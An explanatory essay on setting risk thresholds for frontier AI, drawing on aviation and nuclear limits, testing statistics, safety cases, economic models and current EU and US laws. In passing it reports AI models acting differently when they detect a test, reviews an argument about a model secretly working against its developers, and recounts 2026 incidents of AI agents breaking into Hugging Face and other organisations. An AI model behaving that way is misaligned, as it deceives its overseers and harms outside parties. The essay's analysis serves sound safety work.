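If a society accepts an expected loss of $10 million a year from one AI system, it can tolerate a 1 in 100 chance each year of a $1 billion accident. For a more capable successor that could cause a $10 billion accident, the tolerable yearly chance falls to 1 in 1,000.

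Some regulators are stricter than this about large accidents. The Netherlands' guideline for chemical plants limits the yearly chance of an accident that kills at least 10 people to 1 in 100,000, and of one that kills at least 100 to 1 in 10 million. Ten times the deaths therefore call for a hundredth of the probability. Applied to the example, the two rules soon give very different limits:

| Cost of the accident | Tolerable yearly chance, constant expected loss | Tolerable yearly chance, stricter rule |
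|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| $100 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |

One reason for the stricter rule is that losses do more harm when they are concentrated on fewer people. In a model economists often use to value income, one person who loses half their income suffers as much as about a hundred people combined who each lose 1%, even though the hundred lose twice as much money in total. A very large disaster can also overwhelm the hospitals, insurers and governments that normally limit the damage. Society may not recover from a large enough disaster to learn from it, as it can from small accidents.

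The case against the stricter rule is that a death in a disaster is no worse for the victim than a death on the road. Moving money from road safety to disaster prevention can therefore increase total deaths.

Regulators haven't agreed on how much assurance a given level of harm calls for. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey of limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people. The acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. A regulator basing an AI standard on one of these limits would therefore be choosing among probabilities that differ by a factor of up to 100,000.

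### What the aviation and nuclear numbers mean

Under guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), each kind of failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than 10^-9, or one in a billion, per flight hour. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* traces this limit to the accident record of the 1970s, when there were about four accidents per million flight hours. About a tenth of these, or four per 10 million hours, involved aircraft systems. Regulators aimed to reduce that rate to less than one per 10 million hours, or 10^-7 per hour. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, a large aircraft has perhaps 100 kinds of failure that could kill people, so each is allowed a hundredth of the total, or 10^-9 per hour.

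According to SASSofia (2024), European guidance describes such a failure as one that nobody expects to happen in the entire working life of all aircraft of one type. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the chance of at least one such failure at about 10% if 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years and a system only just meets the limit.

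The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) calls for more than meeting the 10^-9 figure. Designers should also assume that any single component can fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and make sure that the aircraft can still land safely. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the figure excludes software faults.

The best-known US nuclear safety goal is at most 10^-4 core damage accidents per reactor-year, or one for every 10,000 years a reactor runs (Kadak, 2008). Core damage means serious damage to the reactor's fuel. The world has roughly 400 power reactors, so if they all exactly met this goal, one would suffer core damage about every 25 years. Core damage doesn't necessarily harm anyone outside the plant. At Three Mile Island in 1979, much of the core melted, but the containment building held nearly all of the radioactive material. A separate goal, for a large early release of radioactivity,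 is 10^-5 per reactor-year.

What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* explains that both figures stand in for limits on harm to people's health, which take more work to calculate. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, finds large margins between these stand-ins and the health limits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) intended its safety goals for general use rather than for decisions on individual licenses, although its advisory committee recommended in 1996 that it derive guidelines for individual plants from them. NRC's *NUREG-1150* advises caution with any calculated core damage frequency below 10^-5 because of the method's remaining uncertainties.

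These numbers are easy to misread if compared directly. A year has 8,760 hours, so 10^-4 per reactor-year is about 1.1×10^-8 per hour. That is 11 times looser than the limit for one kind of aircraft failure, but about nine times stricter than the target for all of an aircraft's systems combined.

### What carries over to AI

The most useful idea for AI is to assume that any single part can fail. A developer that relies on training its model to refuse dangerous requests should ask what would stop an attacker who got past the refusals. AI developers can also use stand-ins, as the nuclear industry does. Nobody can measure the yearly chance that a model contributes to a mass killing, but a developer can test whether the model has an ability it would need to do so.

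The first problem with applying these numbers to AI is their units. Even a disaster rate of 10^-9 per request would mean an average of ten disasters a year for a model that handled 10 billion requests a year. Keeping the expected number to one per thousand years would require a rate of 10^-13 per request.

AI developers also can't build in a safety margin the way mechanical engineers do. A wing that holds at one and a half times the greatest expected load will also hold at smaller loads. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software has no such continuity, because it fails on particular combinations of inputs rather than when some measurable stress gets too high. With AI models, people deliberately search for those combinations, and a new version replaces each model within months, before it can build up a long service record.

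### Risk tolerances for frontier AI

Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold. Like Anderljung and colleagues, they would use a compute threshold only as a first filter to find models that need a closer look. A capability threshold is an ability that triggers extra safety measures. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. They consider risk thresholds the best basis for decisions in principle, but the hardest to use.

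Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator decides that no model may raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by more than 1 in 100,000. Experts would work out which abilities could push the risk past that limit, such as guiding a beginner through the production of a pathogen, and developers would test for those abilities. Koessler and colleagues say developers have mostly asked whether an ability could lead to disaster, not how likely that is, which can make their thresholds too strict.

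A regulator could also set two limits, as Britain does for nuclear plants. The British regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

Koessler and colleagues don't propose a number for AI. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to choose one, and they show how much depends on details:

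- How many dangers the limit covers. US rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same in total.
- How long the period is. A limit on harm within 12 months would miss a biological weapon that takes years to develop.
- What the comparison is. For existing dangers such as cyberattacks, it usually makes sense to limit the increase that a model causes, called its marginal risk. But if every company measures its model against its competitors' models, each can use the others' recklessness to justify its own.

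The last of these has become a practical problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that many organizations increasingly rely on marginal risk and that developers choose different baselines for it. Suppose a rule lets each new model add up to 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster, compared with the models already on sale. After ten releases, the chance could have risen by one percentage point even though every release followed the rule.

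Developers' own policies are no more precise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one framework 0% on quantifying its risk tolerance, because the framework refers only to "severe harm" and doesn't define it. The framework is evidently Google DeepMind's, since it uses the company's term "Critical Capability Levels".

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) encountered the same gap in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. To review the company's argument, they had to define the harm themselves, as losses above $1 billion, 100–1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Their definition specifies the size of the harm but not what probability of it is acceptable.

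### How far testing can go

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% if p is 3/n. So n trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 10^-6 takes about three million trials without a failure, and 10^-8 takes about three hundred million. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs over 50% more trials to show the same rate.

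For comparison, METR's 228 tasks, with six attempts at each, come to 1,368 trials. Even a perfect score would only show a failure rate below about 1 in 456, and six attempts at the same task aren't really independent.

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A tester with one copy would wait more than a million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

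They noted that the test may still be feasible if a system rarely handles inputs in normal use but a tester can run it quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test input takes a tenth of a second, testing would take only 16 days.

Chatbots partly fit this exception because a developer can run many copies at once. If each answer takes ten seconds, 10,000 copies can produce 300 million answers in about three and a half days. A person or program must then judge the answers, which Butler and Finelli warn can take longer than producing them. For tasks that take a model a whole day, the same number of trials would take the 10,000 copies 82 years.

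Littlewood and Strigini approached the question from the other side and asked what a clean record says about the future. If someone starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, then

chance of running another t hours without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If a program has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance that it will run for another 1,000. For the same chance of a billion more hours, one would first need to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure. Anyone who claims more than that from a short test is relying on what they believed about the program before the test.

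Fixing each fault as it appears helps less and less, because the common faults show up first. In one program that Littlewood and Strigini studied, total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the average time between failures at that point, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Developers who patch ways around a model's safeguards one at a time should expect the same pattern.

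A developer's good record doesn't solve the problem either. If ten earlier products were all safe and nothing else is known, the same kind of reasoning gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next one will be safe. Combining a good record with a long clean test gives more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini found that the improvement isn't dramatic. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard for safety-related electronics, IEC 61508, also recognizes that extremely high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

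AI is harder still to assess, because a model may behave better when it detects signs of a test than it would in real use. Its clean test record is then weaker evidence of safety.

### Combining evidence in a safety case

When tests alone can't show that the probability of harm is low enough, developers can combine the results with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The method began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

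*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* distinguishes three kinds of argument: the model can't do the harm (inability), it could but safeguards will stop it (control), or it could but won't (trustworthiness). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early cases will rely on inability, and that this option will disappear as models cross dangerous thresholds. If so, developers will have to move to arguments that are harder to make just as the possible harm increases.

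Each type of evidence fills a gap left by the others. Tests show how the model behaves on the inputs testers tried. Understanding how the model works can give a reason to expect the same behavior on other inputs. Safeguards limit the damage if that expectation is wrong, and monitoring shows whether the safeguards still work after release.

The benefit of several barriers depends on whether they fail together. If a model's refusals and a separate filter each miss 1 attack in 1,000, and their failures are independent, an attacker gets past both once in a million attempts. If a tenth of the attacks that get past the refusals also get past the filter, the attacker succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. Independence is hard to achieve. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separately written versions of a program failed together more often than they would have by chance, partly because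 the same inputs were difficult for all of them.

### A published example and its weakest step

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a control argument for an imaginary AI assistant that could help beginners cause large-scale harm. By a beginner they mean someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The argument goes like this:

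1. The developer chooses a limit on the extra harm the assistant may cause, measured in expected deaths or dollars a year. Experts use test results to argue that helping beginners along one particular route is the only way it could exceed that limit.
2. Experts write a set of harmful requests that a beginner on that route would need answered. A paid "red team" tries to get useful answers, and the developer records how long that takes. Instead of banning these testers, the developer adds the time that a banned user would need to get a new account.
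3. An "uplift model" turns those delays into risk. If a beginner would need 100 hours with an unprotected assistant and the safeguards add 300, then 400 hours with the protected one give the same chance of success as 100 with the unprotected one. Many people would give up before then.
4. The red team keeps working after release, and the developer buys new attack methods on the black market. If the estimated risk approaches the limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

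Clymer and colleagues tested the one-month deadline by simulating a sudden collapse of all safeguards. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because a beginner still needed time to carry out an attack.

The third step is the weakest. The uplift model multiplies the number of attempts per year by their average chance of success and the damage per success, once with the assistant and once without it.

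Suppose beginners make 10 attempts a year, a success does $100 billion of damage, and each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI. The expected damage is then $100 million a year. An AI assistant without safeguards raises the chance to 1 in 1,000 and the expected damage to $1 billion. With safeguards, the chance is 1.5 in 10,000 and the expected damage is $150 million. The assistant with safeguards therefore adds $50 million a year, which is acceptable if the limit on added damage is $100 million. But if beginners actually make 30 attempts a year, it adds $150 million and exceeds the limit. More red-teaming would not reveal this mistake, because the number of attempts comes from experts' judgment.

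Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but think it is still generally more useful than no model. They could choose pessimistic inputs throughout, but constant false alarms would burden developers needlessly. Their argument also doesn't work for harms that take only a few requests or a few days, such as some cyberattacks. And it assumes that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards, so it would fail if a thief stole the AI model.

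### An outside review of a real case

Google DeepMind published an inability argument for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company claimed that to do severe harm by secretly working against its developers, a model would need both stealth as good as the best humans' and a basic awareness of its own situation. In the company's tests, Gemini didn't show enough of either.

Barrett and colleagues, a team of six, spent about four person-months reviewing the argument. They began with the claim that a model would need exceptional stealth. This assumes that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm. They gave two counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460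 million. In both cases, ordinary controls failed to stop a harmful change that nobody had hidden.

The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did poorly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. They concluded that behavioral tests alone can't provide the assurance a high-stakes release needs.

The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, and Bloomfield helped develop the review method they used, so they may have been inclined to find fault. But the counterexamples don't depend on the method. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in its decision to release the model or had only meant it as research.

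The arithmetic and the two safety cases suggest that when the possible harm is greater, a regulator should ask for a different kind of evidence as well as more of it. For a model whose worst likely failure costs a few million dollars, ordinary tests and incident reports may be enough, because early failures do limited damage and show what to fix. If a single failure could cost $100 billion, even the looser rule in the first table allows a yearly chance of only 1 in 10,000. With a million risky uses a year, that is 1 in 10 billion per use, and a test would need 30 billion trials to confirm that rate. A developer could make such a claim credible only by relying on barriers that still work when the model misbehaves and by having outsiders check the argument.

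### How much to spend on reducing the risk

To estimate what such precautions are worth, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million that US government agencies are willing to spend to prevent one death. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US output per person.

Jones models a single danger that could kill everyone at the end of a ten-year period. The probability is 1% without precautions, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Each additional year's worth of GDP spent halves the removable risk that remains. In the model, people care only about their own lives, not about future generations.

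Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP on precautions every year. Over ten years that comes to 1.58 years of GDP, which cuts the removable part of the risk from 0.5% to 0.17% and the total to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers:

| Change | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
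| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year of GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| As many future people as are alive today also count | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random inputs, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs and zero in a third, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. With the other inputs unchanged, a risk of 0.1% is low enough for the best spending to be zero.

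One percent of US GDP is roughly $300 billion a year, less than half of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend on capital projects in 2026. Nobody knows how much risk a trillion dollars of safety research would remove, and this is the weakest input to a cost-benefit analysis of such spending. Shulman and Thornley conclude in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies doing much more to prevent catastrophes in general, without giving special weight to the distant future.

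### How long to wait

Jones assumes that AI will arrive. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should start using it. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some of the sectors that switched can't go back, and the damage is proportional to how productive the technology has become.

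Waiting is useful because the longer a technology is used without a disaster, the less likely it is to be dangerous. In one example, the technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. If nothing has happened after 20 years, the chance that it is dangerous has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The best policy is to adopt the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and add the others as confidence in its safety grows.

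In their model, surprisingly, faster progress can justify slower adoption. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8%, it should take almost 60. Faster growth makes the permanent damage from a disaster grow faster, and it makes the benefits lost to a short delay smaller relative to the huge benefits that come later. This is the closest economic theory comes to supporting the claim that rapid progress in AI is itself a reason for more caution.

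The result depends heavily on three assumptions. The first is that a disaster costs a sector more than the new technology produces in it. If damages are smaller, the result reverses and faster growth justifies faster adoption. Even a small chance of large damages, however, is a reason to wait longer.

Another is the discount rate of 4% a year, which sets how much less a future dollar counts than one today. A permanent loss that starts at $1 billion a year and grows with the technology is worth about $71 billion today if growth is 2.6%, but $500 billion if it is 3.8%. Growth of 3.8% nearly cancels the discounting, so distant losses make up most of the total. If the growth rate equaled the discount rate, almost no adoption would be optimal in the model.

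The third assumption, that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology, seems the least realistic for AI. Forty years without a disaster would be little evidence of safety if hardly anyone had used the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might speed up learning or add to the risk, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

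In their model, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax equal to the rest of the damage would correct this. A government that can't set a separate tax for each sector could still bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that in many situations, making companies pay for harm afterwards works better than restricting them beforehand. That makes sense when the company can pay, but it couldn't pay for the worst disasters.

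### Calculating with unknown probabilities

Almost every important input to these calculations is a guess. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts. Jones's 1% is below the median answer in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which was 5% or 10% depending on the question. Koessler and colleagues list the reasons for doubt: there are few past incidents to learn from, rare disasters are hard to estimate in any field, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might attack. A company that needs a low number can also choose its assumptions to get one. A precise-looking result may then be worse than admitting ignorance, because people will trust it.

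A developer that releases a model accepts some level of risk, whether or not anyone writes it down. Uncertainty about the probability is not a reason to treat it as zero. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. In Jones's model the benefit of spending is proportional to the risk, so only the average risk matters. Here the average is about 0.5%, and the optimal spending is about 8% of GDP. For the same reason, the optimal spending is zero in a third of Jones's runs, but this doesn't mean there is a one in three chance that doing nothing is the right policy, because a government has to decide before it knows which run describes the real world.

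This reply also has a weakness, because averaging gives a lot of influence to whoever supplies the most alarming guess. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing a risk into steps and asking different people about each one. For a biological attack, one group might estimate how much a model helps with obtaining a pathogen and another how much it helps with releasing it, so that nobody can easily steer the total. They would let the results inform decisions but not settle them until the estimates improve. Better estimates would be valuable because Jones's answer rises from nothing to 8% of GDP as the risk rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, and no one can yet tell those two risks apart.

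## What current laws demand, and how their thresholds age

The laws now in force in Europe and the United States mostly require frontier developers to look for serious risks, write down how they manage them and report accidents. No law in either place requires a developer to show that the chance of a disaster is below a stated level. Most of the laws use a FLOP threshold to decide which models they cover, and that threshold gets easier to reach every year.

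### Two early attempts

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the 10^26 FLOP threshold that Anderljung and colleagues had proposed a few months before, and set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies training models above these thresholds had to tell the federal government about the models, the results of their safety tests, and how they protected the parameters from theft, but the order set no standard that the models had to meet.

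President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The first publicly known model above the order's reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok 3, came out a month later (Epoch AI, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025).

California's legislature went further in August 2024 with SB 1047. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP of computing that cost more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and other critical harms, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it applied only to the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous.

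The current rules are milder than SB 1047, except that European fines can be large:

| | What triggers it | Who first judges the safety evidence | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the European Commission | The developer | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP, with the main duties only above $500 million in revenue | The developer | $1 million per violation |
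| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | The developer | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
| US Executive Order 14409 | A classified test of hacking ability | Federal agencies | None in the order |

### The European Union

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold that it considers equally powerful, for example because of its test scores or its number of users.

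Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behavior. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. A developer that follows it defines levels of risk for four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The developer decides in advance which levels it will accept and sends the Commission's AI Office a report justifying each model's release.

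This is the closest any of these regimes comes to requiring a safety case. But each developer chooses its own acceptable level of risk, the code doesn't specify a probability, and developers don't need the AI Office's approval before selling a model.

The AI Office could not enforce these duties until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, test models itself, order changes, have a model withdrawn and impose fines, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, called the supervision before August "very cooperative".

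The break-in at Hugging Face was the first serious test of the AI Act. OpenAI confirmed in July that two of its models were responsible. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations.

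It's unclear whether the Act applies to such cases. Its duties mostly concern models that a company puts on the European market, and a model can escape from a test before anyone has offered it for sale. Lawyers dispute how far the law reaches (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In late November the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU, and what the two companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

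Checking the answers requires staff, and the unit that evaluates models had 36 shortly before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In an open letter summarized by Uuk, three civil society groups and several researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers say about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about compute and test results.

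The fines are large enough to matter. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion, so a fine of 3% of this year's revenue could exceed $1 billion. The same percentage of its 2025 revenue would be about $135 million, little more than a day of its recent spending on compute.

### California and New York

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, took effect on January 1, 2026. A developer above both of its thresholds must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally, which matters because developers may use a powerful model for months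 before releasing it.

The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. This definition, like the one Barrett and colleagues wrote for their review, specifies the size of the harm but not its acceptable probability. A developer that published a lax framework and followed it could comply. The $1 million maximum penalty is small, since Anthropic spends that much on compute about every 13 minutes.

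The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to drop the ban and rewrite the act along the lines of SB 53. The rewritten law gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

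### Washington's tests before release

In June 2026, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) directed federal agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability instead of setting a compute threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models do well enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order calls this voluntary and says that it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing.

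Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them until July 1. On June 26, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues from these events that the program is "voluntary" in name only. Adam Conner wrote both this article and a Lawfare piece making the same case, so the two represent one opinion, and the think tank is a longstanding critic of the president.

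Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully create a licensing system without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly block one. But the government got much the same result from export controls, which already had a legal basis. Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that industry executives said bypassing the government's review would be risky.

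Conner is right that a few companies now need the government's approval in practice. Unlike an ordinary license, though, this approval has no public standard that applicants can read. The administration finished its framework in early August but still hadn't published it in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered. People familiar with the framework told Ramkumar that it applies only to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. Makers of open-weight American models are exempt, even though nobody can withdraw such a model after its release.

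The order asks for less proof of safety than the word "licensing" suggests. The government spends about a month checking for one kind of dangerous ability, and the developer doesn't have to argue that the model is safe. The order includes no comparable test for biological misuse or loss of control. The Congressional Research Service also warns of gaps if developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find problems.

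### Bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a statute to replace any of this. A bipartisan draft in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). OpenAI proposed its own version, which would turn the state laws into a federal law and then override the states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the models for OpenAI's version.

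The most relevant bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July. It would require risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The audits would go beyond California's law by having someone other than the developer examine the evidence.

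Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centers. Any bill that hasn't passed by early January will have to start again in the new Congress.

### How a fixed threshold ages

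If something grows by a factor of g each year, it takes 1/log₁₀(g) years to grow tenfold. Applied to the trends from earlier sections, this gives:

| Trend | Yearly rate | Time for a tenfold change |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest models | 5-fold | 17 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| Computing per dollar | 1.49-fold | 5.8 years |

The first row means that a threshold set at the training compute of today's largest model will, in 17 months, cover models trained with a tenth as much compute as the largest model at that time. When Anderljung and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 2023, it was five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4. GPT-6 Astra's training compute is more than nine times that threshold and 94 times the European one.

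Computing also gets cheaper. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, a run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $100 million in 2025. If chips keep improving at the same rate, that run will cost about $10 million in 2031, and a run of 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, will cost about $1 million. Anderljung and colleagues argued that anyone who could afford to cross the threshold could afford to comply, but at those prices this will no longer be true. California and New York protect small companies with the revenue test, but the European presumption has no such exemption.

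A threshold set in dollars goes out of date more slowly than one set in compute. Each year, SB 1047's $100 million would have bought about 1.49 times as much compute as the year before, so the amount of compute needed to reach the threshold would have risen automatically, though much more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs.

A fixed compute threshold covers more and more ordinary models over time, and the models below it also become more capable. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability 3-fold a year, then in about two years a developer will be able to match GPT-6 Astra with less than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI cites estimates from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, which would put the date between 16 months and nearly four years away. The slower estimates may be more realistic for smaller developers, since Gundlach and colleagues found that some improvements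 save the most compute at large scales.

These two problems need opposite corrections. Raising the threshold would free regulators from checking hundreds of unremarkable models, but it would also exempt models as capable as those that alarm governments now.

### How many models the thresholds catch

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028 (90% interval: 103 to 306), and that 81 will exceed 10^26 FLOP (45 to 148). Kumar and Manning projected the total compute that the world would use for AI, assuming growth of about 4.1-fold a year. They allocated 30–40% of that compute to training models for release, then divided this share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90% of all training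 compute.

Epoch AI projected the largest training run of each year from investment, chip prices and run length, then estimated how many other models would be trained at each level of compute below it. Its middle forecast for the 10^26 FLOP threshold was 10 models by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by the start of 2028 and over 200 by the start of 2030. This forecast reaches these counts about a year earlier than Kumar and Manning's. Epoch AI's range was wide, from 10 to 80 models at the start of 2027, mainly because nobody knew how many developers would keep up with the leader.

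Kumar and Manning reported that, as of April 2025, about 30 models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and two exceeded 10^26. The later forecasts are hard to check because so many recent models have no compute estimate, but the size of the largest training run provides an indirect check. Epoch AI's middle forecast assumed 4.6-fold annual growth, which would have taken the record from Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP to about 3×10^27 by September 2026. The largest publicly known run is less than a third of that size. Either growth is behind the middle forecast, and the number of models probably is too, or the missing models exist and their developers haven't disclosed them.

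The forecasts are only a rough guide to a regulator's workload. European law doesn't apply to models sold only in China, and it may not cover image and video generators. But a company that substantially modifies someone else's model can acquire duties of its own. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because they share a base, although a regulator might want to examine them separately.

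By a rough count, the EU's evaluation unit would be too small to review every new model above the EU threshold in depth. Barrett and colleagues needed about four person-months to review one argument about one danger from one model. At that rate, the unit's 36 people could complete 108 such reviews a year if they did nothing else, enough to cover four dangers for each of 27 models. Kumar and Manning's middle forecast implies an average of about 37 new models a year above the threshold between April 2025 and the end of 2028, with the number rising each year.

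### Is compute a good first filter?

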